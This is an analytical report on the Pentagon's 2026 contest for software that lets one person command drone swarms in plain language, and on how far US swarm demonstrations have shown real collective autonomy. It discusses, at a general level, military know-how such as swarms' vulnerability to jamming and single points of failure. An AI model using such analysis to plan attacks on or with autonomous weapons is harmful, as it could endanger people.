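On 13 January 2026 the Pentagon opened a contest, with prizes of up to $100 million, for software that would let one person direct a mixed group of uncrewed aircraft, boats and ground vehicles in ordinary language. It calls the software an Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator. The contest was supposed to take about six months, but there were still no public results in early December. In a separate experiment on 8 January, three small drones guided by a fourth blew up three dummy tanks.

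### The contest

The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) ran the contest with the Navy and the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which had taken over Replicator. The group's director, Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, wanted commanders to state effects, limits, timing and priorities in plain language, "not by clicking through menus or programming behaviors", according to DIU (2026).

Companies had 12 days to apply. Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm ‘orchestrator’* reports that those selected had to be ready to start testing within ten days of being notified. No company could join after the first stage, and any that failed a stage was eliminated.

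The contest had five stages, according to a Bloomberg report published by NDTV as *Anthropic Made Pitch In Drone Swarm Contest During Pentagon Feud*. The first involved only software, and real vehicles came later. The later stages covered "target-related awareness and sharing" and finally "launch to termination". The Decoder's *Musk's companies join Pentagon competition for voice-controlled autonomous drone swarms* takes the last phrase to include attacking targets, though it could mean a mission from take-off to finish. But a DIU official said the software would directly affect the systems' "lethality", so the Pentagon did have armed drones in mind.

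The published requirements say more about communication and control than about weapons. The software had to:

- accept orders by voice, text or touch
- run on existing vehicles with little modification and stay within limits set by the operator, as NextGen Defense reported
- keep working when radio contact comes and goes
- show operators honestly whether they are in contact, to prevent "false assumptions of control"
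- keep logs that people can review later, according to the website AI Spectrum India.

The idea of talking to robots predated the contest. Strachan's *Team Players* describes an Army research system called JUDI that let soldiers hold two-way conversations with robots, and a commercial product, Anura, that takes spoken orders for drones. Anura's maker told Breaking Defense that it had tested voice-operated drones in the field for Army special operators. A University of Michigan project used language models to help one person manage ten or more vehicles. The contest set the harder task of building a single program that could command many types of vehicle from different makers while an enemy jammed the radio.

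### From one sentence to a set of orders

One of DIU's example orders, which Breaking Defense quotes, tells a group of vehicles to stay where they are, save battery and await new tasks "unless a threat crosses Line Bravo". A soldier who had been at the morning briefing would probably know what to do, but software has to turn the sentence into tasks and limits for each vehicle and a trigger that ends the wait.

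DIU has not published an example translation, so the table works through the order for an imaginary group of two boats and two quadcopters guarding a harbour.

| Part of the order | What the software must specify | A possible mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in place | A position for each vehicle, and how far it may stray | A boat drifts away from the harbour mouth |
| Save battery | Which motors and sensors to switch off | The software turns off the camera that would have seen the threat |
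| Await new tasks | Who may give them, and what to do if the battery runs low first | A quadcopter waits until it can no longer get home |
| "A threat" | Which objects count, and how certain the software must be | A fishing boat counts as a threat |
| "Crosses Line Bravo" | Where the line is, and what counts as crossing it | A boat sailing beside the line sets off the trigger |
| "Unless" | What the vehicles do after the trigger | They attack when the commander expected a warning |

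The first two parts conflict. A hovering quadcopter drains its battery quickly, so it can save power only by landing, where its camera covers much less. A boat with its engine off in a current of half a knot drifts more than 900 metres in an hour. The software might keep one quadcopter in the air at a time and restart a boat's engine whenever the boat drifted 50 metres. That plan is sensible, but the commander did not ask for it, and other plans would fit the words just as well.

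Even "crosses" needs a definition. Suppose a fishing boat sails parallel to Line Bravo, 50 metres outside it, and the position readings have a typical error (one standard deviation) of 50 metres. Each reading then has about a 16 per cent chance of putting the boat on the wrong side. If a single reading is enough to set off the trigger, the chance of a false alarm in ten independent readings is

1 − 0.84¹⁰ ≈ 0.83.

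Requiring three such readings in a row cuts the chance to about 3 per cent, but it lets a real attacker get further in before the vehicles react. An engineer can settle this trade-off in advance, but the commander should know which choice the engineer made.

The most serious gap is that the order uses "unless" to set when the group should stop waiting, but doesn't specify what it should do next. Strachan warns that language models tend to fill such gaps with assumptions and have no built-in understanding of rules of engagement. The group would only keep watch if the software assumed it should warn the commander. If the software assumed it should attack, armed vehicles would strike whatever it classed as a threat. Humans would have selected at most a type of target, so the group would be an autonomous weapon under Directive 3000.09.

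### Where a person could catch a mistake

Mistakes are easiest to correct before the vehicles move. The software could draw its plan on a map, list its assumptions and wait for approval. Repeating the commander's words would be less useful, because it would show that the software had recorded "Line Delta", for example, but not that it had classified a fishing boat as a threat.

A commander could also notice a problem while the group is waiting, perhaps because a boat on the display has drifted. When the trigger condition is met, the software could display the approaching vessel and prompt the commander for instructions. Afterwards, people could use the logs to find where the translation went wrong, but that would only help with later orders.

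Having the software ask a person before it fires is the best protection against attacking the wrong vessel, but it needs a working radio link. It also conflicts with one aim of the contest, which Breaking Defense describes as software that adapts its plan to new information without freezing up and asking for new instructions. That makes sense for steering around a buoy, but for weapons the software could follow a different rule and hold fire if nobody answers. An attacker could then protect itself by jamming the link. Strachan argues that people should spell out any authority they delegate and be able to take it back, which favours holding fire.

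### Plain language compared with a menu of plays

In OFFSET, the commander of the CCAST swarm could order the survey of a building with two clicks. This preset play always meant the same thing, and the team could rehearse it. Plain language lets a commander give orders that aren't on a menu. Another of DIU's examples, which Strachan quotes, is to follow a vessel at 20 kilometres while avoiding its radar. With a menu, somebody would have to write a play for that, or the operator would have to build one from simpler parts. Plain language should also require less training, since the aim is to let any member of the armed forces give orders.

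What the commander loses is predictability. A menu of 20 plays gives testers 20 behaviours to check. If an order can also include any combination of ten conditions, such as radio silence or a time limit, the number of possible orders is

20 × 2¹⁰ = 20,480.

People can also word each of those orders in many ways, and a small difference in wording might change the result, so testers would have to rely on a sample.

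The contrast may be less sharp in practice. AI Spectrum India reports that DIU wanted the software to convert spoken orders into a common format and then choose actions from "platform playbooks". If so, an orchestrator would still use a menu, but software would choose from it. That would limit the harm from a misunderstanding, because the software could pick the wrong play or send it to the wrong place but could not invent a new behaviour. It would also limit the flexibility Donovan wanted, since a commander could get only what the playbooks contain. A sensible compromise might be to let commanders order movement and searches in their own words but require them to select targets on a screen.

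### OpenAI's part and the other entrants

The Pentagon has not published a list of entrants, so the names come mainly from people who spoke anonymously to Bloomberg.

| Company | Reported part in the contest |
|---|---|
| SpaceX and its subsidiary xAI | Selected, and expected to work on the whole project |
| OpenAI | A partner in two selected bids, one of them led by Applied Intuition, which makes autonomous vehicles |
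| Palantir | Selected, but its role is not public |
| Google | Selected, then withdrew on 11 February |
| Anthropic | Applied, but not selected |

Defense Magazine's *SpaceX Enters the Pentagon’s High-Stakes Race for Voice-Controlled Drone Swarms* also links Sierra Nevada Corporation and Noda AI to OpenAI's bids. UAS Vision's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest* reports that Google told the government it lacked the resources to continue, but that records Bloomberg saw show its withdrawal followed an internal ethics review.

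Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* (2026) cites two people who said OpenAI's technology would only translate commanders' spoken orders into digital instructions. It would not operate the swarm, connect to the weapons or have authority over targets. NDTV later reported that Bloomberg had reviewed the Applied Intuition bid, which placed OpenAI's technology in "mission control", where it would help translate voice commands. In April, UAS Vision still listed OpenAI among the companies selected and reported no change in its role. But these accounts describe the company's plans, and there is no public description of what its software did in the later stages.

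Some defence officials wanted generative AI limited to translation for everyone. DroneDJ's *SpaceX, xAI join secretive $100M drone challenge* (2026) reports that several people familiar with the contest thought this limit critical because language models make errors. SpaceX and xAI's work went beyond translation, but they could still use software other than a language model to control their drones.

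The limit is useful, but the Line Bravo order shows why it may not keep a translator entirely out of targeting. If OpenAI's software passes on the word "threat" and a person or another program defines it, the software has only translated. If the software turns "threat" into "any vessel moving faster than 20 knots", it has helped choose the targets, even though it has no authority over them. Which happens depends on the format the translator must produce, and none of the teams has published one.

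Anthropic had proposed a somewhat larger role for its model, Claude, which would have translated the commander's intent and coordinated the drones. A person familiar with the bid told Bloomberg that the proposal did not use AI for autonomous targeting or weapons decisions, and that people would have been able to monitor and stop the system. The first limit matters more, because the ability to stop the system would not by itself have left the choice of target to a person.

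### The live strike of 8 January

Troops launched four first-person-view drones in the first experiment of Swarm Forge, a Pentagon effort to test ways of fighting with and against AI-enabled systems. One drone acted as the leader, and the other three flew into inflatable tanks almost simultaneously. Software from the defence company Auterion coordinated them. The Pentagon's research and engineering branch released a video of the experiment on 14 January. *5 Ways the Pentagon Is Upping Its Drone Game* (Host, 2026) cites a DefenseScoop report that this was the first "kinetic" drone swarm on US soil, meaning the first to make a real strike.

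The claim to be first depends on what counts as a drone swarm. The Golden Horde bombs had already divided up targets over New Mexico, and two of the Army's loitering munitions had struck simultaneously at EDGE21, though there was no report that they divided the task between them.

The two descriptions of how the group chose its targets are hard to reconcile. The video's narrator said that the leader drone "will identify what needs to be hit" and the other three would attack. Auterion told Breaking Defense that a single human operator designated the targets and left the details to the software. The operator may have marked the tanks on the leader's video, and the leader then passed their positions to the others. Or the operator may have approved a search for tanks, and the leader found them. Under the Pentagon's definitions, the drones would have been semi-autonomous in the first case and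 probably autonomous in the second.

Auterion's account is more specific, and the company should know how its own software worked, though it also has an interest in reassuring people. According to Auterion, one person chose all three targets. Neither Breaking Defense nor Host mentions a separate approval for each strike. The drones hit within seconds of each other, which would have left little time for separate approvals during the attack, but the operator could have approved all three strikes together beforehand.

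It is also uncertain how much the drones adjusted to each other. DroneDJ's article says a true military swarm has no single point of failure. Nobody has said whether another drone could have replaced the leader, as one could at Camp Roberts. If none could, shooting down the leader might have stopped the whole attack.

The operator's task was far simpler than the one in the contest. The three targets were inflatable tanks, with no reported civilians or decoys. The accounts do not mention spoken orders, so the strike provides no evidence about whether software can interpret them safely.

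### Who will give the orders

The Pentagon gave its latest known update on the contest on 19 November. Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026) relays the statement, which says the results will become public when the contest is complete. The update describes the evaluation partly in the past tense, so testing may already have ended by then. It does not identify any winners or give vehicle counts or error rates. Senior Chief Petty Officer Max Strasiser, a Navy SEAL, said the software "places the operator at the center" and that the companies' work would reduce operators' workload, but the Pentagon has not released measurements to check this against.

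Strasiser is also one of two leaders of Project Agincourt, the team setting up a new Autonomous Warfare Command. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced the team and the command on 30 September, according to Vincent (2026) in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command to fuse and enhance military drone*. The armed services had already lost some of their authority over drones to a new Pentagon office in July, Scanlon (2026) reported in *Hegseth creates powerful new drone office, pulling authority from the military services*.

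*Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a 30 November memo that gives the command's timetable. The Pentagon plans to send President Trump its choice of a four-star commander by 7 January 2027, and the command should begin operating by 1 October 2027. The command needs legislation from Congress, although the memo states that Hegseth can delegate existing powers if Congress passes none.

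It is not yet clear whether the new commander would direct swarms in battle or mainly supply them to other commanders. The memo's mission statement covers integrating the armed forces with industry and building uncrewed systems quickly and cheaply, which suggests supply. Hegseth also wants to move decisions closer to front-line units. If those units command the swarms, a junior officer or a sergeant could be the person who says "Line Bravo".

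The person commanding the drones may be a specialist. The memo set 4 December as the date for directing the services to create career fields in robotics, but the orchestrator is meant for people with no special training. The two plans are compatible if specialists maintain the drones and write the playbooks while other troops give the orders. But even CCAST's expert commanders struggled when their software failed, and someone who had learned only to give a swarm spoken orders might not know what to do when the software could no longer interpret them.

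## How much collective autonomy the demonstrations showed

After an orchestrator turns a commander's sentence into orders, the vehicles have to carry them out together, and the public evidence that they can is uneven. None of the seven demonstrations compared below passed more than three of six basic tests of collective autonomy, and no public account describes vehicles in any of them coordinating while an opponent jammed their radio links. In several, drones or boats divided up work and responded to each other, though often in smaller groups than the headlines suggested.

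### Six tests

1. Unplanned event: did the group change what it was doing when something happened that was not in its plan? The organisers may know about the event, as long as they have not told the software.
2. No central computer: did the vehicles decide among themselves, so that losing one computer would not stop the group?
3. Losses: when some members dropped out, did the others cover for them?
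4. Jamming: did the group keep coordinating while somebody interfered with its radio links?
5. Realistic targets: did the vehicles have to recognise something that looked like the real thing, without printed markers?
6. Repeated runs: did the team run the trial more than once and publish what went wrong?

A group that fails the second test can still be a swarm, but an enemy could stop it by destroying or cutting off the central computer or a leader drone that no other drone can replace.

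The sixth test in the table sets a low standard, requiring only several runs and an open account of the failures. Two good flights prove little, because a system that fails half the time has a one in four chance of succeeding twice in a row. To be 95 per cent confident that a system fails in fewer than one run in ten, a team needs 29 runs without a failure (0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.047). The test doesn't require this because none of the seven teams has published such a record.

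### The results

"Shown" means a published account describes, in some detail, the group using the ability. "Claimed only" means officials or developers described the ability without enough detail to check it. "Not shown" means no public account describes the ability, or the system worked another way. "Unknown" means the accounts mention the subject but don't give enough information to judge.

| Demonstration | Unplanned event | No central computer | Losses | Jamming | Realistic targets | Repeated runs |
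|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boats, Chesapeake Bay, 2016 | Shown | Unknown | Claimed only | Not shown | Shown | Not shown |
| Fifty aircraft, Camp Roberts, 2015 | Not shown | Shown | Claimed only | Not shown | Not shown | Shown |
| LOCUST, 2016 | Not shown | Claimed only | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown |
| Perdix, 2016 | Not shown | Claimed only | Claimed only | Not shown | Not shown | Claimed only |
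| OFFSET, final exercise, 2021 | Shown | Not shown | Shown | Not shown | Not shown | Shown |
| Golden Horde, 2020–2021 | Claimed only | Claimed only | Not shown | Unknown | Unknown | Shown |
| Army EDGE22, 2022 | Unknown | Unknown | Claimed only | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown |

Only eight of the 42 marks are "shown", and some of those are generous. For example, the boats on the Chesapeake Bay had to recognise real vessels, but researchers had loaded images of them beforehand. Defense One called the Navy's boat manoeuvres "very simple" and LOCUST's "choreographed". Both descriptions are fair, but a simple manoeuvre in response to a real intruder is better evidence of collective autonomy than an elaborate formation that people planned in advance.

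OFFSET has the most "shown" marks. Its drones found new routes when other vehicles blocked them, although the commander dealt with most of the bigger surprises. Both teams relied on central software at the final exercise, but smaller OFFSET experiments, such as the one with four rovers at Camp Shelby, ran without it. The programme's scale was also an advance. Taranta and colleagues compare their fleet of more than 250 vehicles with several research systems that other teams had tested on ten robots or fewer.

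Golden Horde is marked "shown" for repeated runs because AFRL admitted that the first two bombs had missed and explained why. It is marked "unknown" for jamming because AFRL has not said whether anyone jammed the radio link between the bombs, though there was a GPS jammer on the range.

The best public evidence on jamming comes from a programme outside the table, DARPA's CODE, although its tests used at most six real drones.

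A "not shown" mark means only that the trial cannot support a claim about that ability, not that the trial failed. Nobody sent the fifty aircraft at Camp Roberts to look for targets, for example.

### How announcements outrun the evidence

Announcements and headlines often count every drone launched as having cooperated. The table compares the headline number in four trials with the size of the largest group for which there is good evidence of cooperation.

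| Trial | Headline number | Best-supported number acting together |
|---|---|---|
| James River boats, 2014 | 13 | 5 |
| Camp Roberts, 2015 | 50 | 20 |
| Perdix, 2016 | 103 | 8 |
| EDGE22, 2022 | 28 | 7 |

The numbers in the last column are minimums. All 103 Perdix drones may well have coordinated, but the clearest film shows only eight, which is weak evidence about the full swarm because coordination gets harder as a swarm grows.

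Simulated vehicles can also inflate the total. One OFFSET commander controlled 226 vehicles, but at least 43 of them were simulated.

Prepared markers are much easier to find than real vehicles, which soldiers try to conceal. Steckler (2026), in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, reports that the best object-detection models for small onboard computers perform roughly 30 per cent worse than their laboratory versions. Russian and Ukrainian troops also use inflatable and plywood decoys, smokescreens and cloaks that hide body heat. A swarm that found hundreds of tagged objects in a mock town might therefore find far fewer real targets.

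Video is persuasive, but it proves only that something happened once. GovConWire's *The Drone Swarm* presented the Pentagon's Perdix film with the three behaviours from the official announcement and no measurements. Suppose a behaviour works in only 30 per cent of runs. A team that films ten runs still has a

1 − 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.97

chance of getting at least one good film. Nothing suggests that the Perdix team picked its film this way, but viewers cannot rule it out without a record of the other runs.

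### What outside analysts have found

Most outside analysts consider swarming immature, though they disagree about what counts as a swarm. The harshest, Bates and Quick (2025), interviewed at least a hundred experts for *Drones Aren’t Swarming Yet — But They Could* and reported "no evidence of true drone swarming, anywhere". They do not count drones that follow a leader, or a hundred drones under one operator, as swarms.

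They illustrate the difference with two imaginary groups of 500 drones. In the first, each drone follows a script and attacks an enemy near it. In the second, the drones agree on which drone will attack which target. Ten drones in the first group might dive at the same target while another escapes, whereas the second group would spread out its attacks. The second group can also keep its shared plan if the enemy jams its links to headquarters, as long as the short-range links between drones still work.

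This definition is too strict, because drones that follow a leader can still adjust to each other. Bates also runs a start-up that sells the kind of software the article recommends. But the two are right that few American teams have demonstrated a swarm without a single point of failure. In the table, only the fifty aircraft at Camp Roberts are marked "shown" for working without a central computer, and they were flying a simple formation.

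Bates and Quick want the Pentagon to borrow the methods data centres use to keep one shared record across many computers, even when some fail. Many of these methods require more than half of the computers to agree before anything changes, so that two groups that have lost contact cannot make conflicting decisions. If jamming split a swarm of 100 drones into groups of 60 and 40, only the larger group could keep making joint decisions, and after an even split neither could. A military swarm would need a rule for an even split, perhaps one that let each half continue searching but not attack.

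*The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes current technology as one operator controlling many vehicles. It argues that focusing on fully autonomous swarms would miss gains already within reach, such as one operator using a planning app to direct tens of long-range drones. This is a good reason to buy software like OFFSET's even if it relies on a central computer, though such software is less useful where an enemy can cut the link to that computer.

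Steckler, who served as an Army aviation officer, likewise calls swarming immature and vulnerable to jamming, and says at least one pilot still controls each swarm. The head of The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company that makes drone autonomy software, said in a January 2026 interview that the state of swarming was "overstated". These judgements rest mainly on the war in Ukraine rather than on American trials, but drones there face jamming, losses and real targets every day.

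Government bodies have also been cautious. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, looked mainly at civilian uses. Its *Drone Swarm Technologies* (2023) found that most applications were still relatively simple and that tracking many drones in uncontrolled surroundings remained a significant challenge. In January 2026, the Congressional Research Service still did not consider swarming ready to deploy.

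The Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, offers one explanation for the lack of evidence on jamming. Its *Test and Evaluation Resources* reported in early 2025 that no US test range had enough equipment to imitate an advanced enemy's jamming of GPS and data links. Aviation rules also sometimes limit how often ranges can jam GPS. In the next year's *Test and Evaluation Resources*, DOT&E was still asking for more jammers, and for places to operate several uncrewed systems together while instruments recorded the results. An earlier DOT&E report found no range ready to test fully autonomous systems realistically, according to *Testing office moving toward portable testing kits for AI and autonomous systems* (DiNardo, 2024).

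The teams could hardly test against jammers that the ranges did not have, which partly excuses them. Without those jammers, the Pentagon would also struggle to find out whether a swarm works before buying it. Steckler reports that a Pentagon memo in May 2025 cut the test office's staff by nearly 74 per cent and its budget by 80 per cent, which may have made the problem worse.

### The programme managers' replies

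Managers can reasonably reply that a demonstration is meant to reduce one risk at a time. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that after the first Golden Horde flight, principal investigator Steven Stockbridge said he was "very pleased" because the bombs' networked parts had performed well and the team understood why the bombs had missed. AFRL's Colonel Garry Haase called the flight a foundation for putting the technology into other weapons, according to Space Daily's *AFRL demonstrates first collaborative weapon technologies*. General Arnold Bunch later said the flights had given the Air Force a technical baseline for its simulations.

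OFFSET's use of printed tags was sound engineering because it made failures easier to trace. If a team tests radios, target recognition and coordination between drones together for the first time and the trial fails, it may not be able to tell which part was at fault.

But separate successes do not guarantee that the parts will work together. Suppose a mission depends on five abilities, each of which works 90 per cent of the time. If their failures are independent, the whole mission succeeds only

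0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59

of the time. The parts can also interfere with each other, and CNAS (2025) treats interactions between autonomous systems as a testing problem of their own. At some point a team has to combine jamming, losses and realistic targets in one trial, and no public account describes an American swarm trial that did so.

Managers can also reply that some results are secret. They are secret with good reason, because publishing the kind of jamming that defeats a swarm would help an enemy. But secrecy has also made it harder for Congress to check the work. The Congressional Research Service reports that some members had difficulty getting information about Replicator.

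Some outsiders, including GAO's auditors, have seen secret material. The auditors interviewed more than 200 officials about the Navy's robotic systems and wrote a classified report in March 2025. The public version, GAO's *Robotic Autonomous Systems* (2026), describes decades of research with "limited success" in turning it into purchasing programmes. The Navy is therefore unlikely to have had many successful secret programmes, at least up to March 2025, but this does not establish how well secret swarms coordinate. The services could publish some basic facts, such as how many runs they made and how many failed, without revealing much.

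### Why so few swarms reached the field

The Congressional Research Service uses the common term "valley of death" for the gap between a prototype and a weapon that troops can use. A research office can pay for a demonstration, but one of the military services then has to find the money to buy and maintain the system. Perdix may have ended in this gap.

For the Navy, GAO blames frequent changes of leadership and an organisation that divides its work by type of vessel or aircraft. The Navy has to weigh spending on robots against spending on ships, submarines and aircraft carriers. Swarm software is especially hard to fund because it could be used in boats, submarines and aircraft, so no single office has a strong reason to pay for it. The Navy has since put one executive in charge of buying robotic systems, which may help.

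Immature technology is another obstacle. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) argues that the Pentagon could deliver weapons faster if it required mature technologies. On the public evidence, a swarm that has to operate under jamming would not yet meet that standard. Some Ukrainian units avoid jamming by connecting each drone to its pilot with a fibre-optic cable. The cable protects the link between a pilot and one drone, but drones in a swarm usually depend on radio links to each other.

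Troops also need instructions and a reason to trust the system. Steckler writes that Replicator's drones arrived without guidance on how units should use them. During the Navy's fighting with Yemen's Houthi forces in 2024, one warship captain put off installing an AI-based software update because of doubts about using it in combat. Using a swarm that chose its own tasks would require much more trust than installing that update.

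Overly positive reports can make this worse. For about a decade the Army paired Apache helicopters with an ageing drone called the Shadow, which struggled to keep up with them. Some units left their Shadows at home when they deployed. Yet the Army was still publishing papers praising the pairing in 2024, months after announcing it would end the programme. Steckler, whose squadron won an award partly for its commitment to the pairing, blames a culture that promotes people who report success. Soldiers who have seen this have good reason to doubt an announcement about a swarm.

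The services kept some useful parts, such as the Coyote interceptor and the seekers that home in on jammers, but neither needs a swarm. The Navy's target boats are an exception, because one person directs them as a group.

The Pentagon has recently put more effort into buying drones in large numbers. The Defense Innovation Board's *A Pathway to Scaling Unmanned Weapons Systems* (2024) argued that uncrewed weapons would matter only if industry could produce enough of them and the military could field them at scale. A proven design can reach the field quickly. The LUCAS, an American attack drone copied from Iran's Shahed, flew in combat less than a year after its maker won a contract in summer 2025.

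Cooperation may reach the field first in small groups of larger aircraft. Stassis (2026), in *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers*, reported that the Air Force's new uncrewed fighters had flown together under the control of autonomy software and practised tactics against aircraft beyond visual range. Aircraft of that size can carry sensors and computers that a small drone cannot. The Army plans to obtain millions of drones, and Steckler expects the result to be many cheap ones that people fly and far fewer large autonomous ones. That is almost the reverse of the cheap, self-directing swarm that LOCUST and Perdix were meant to lead to.
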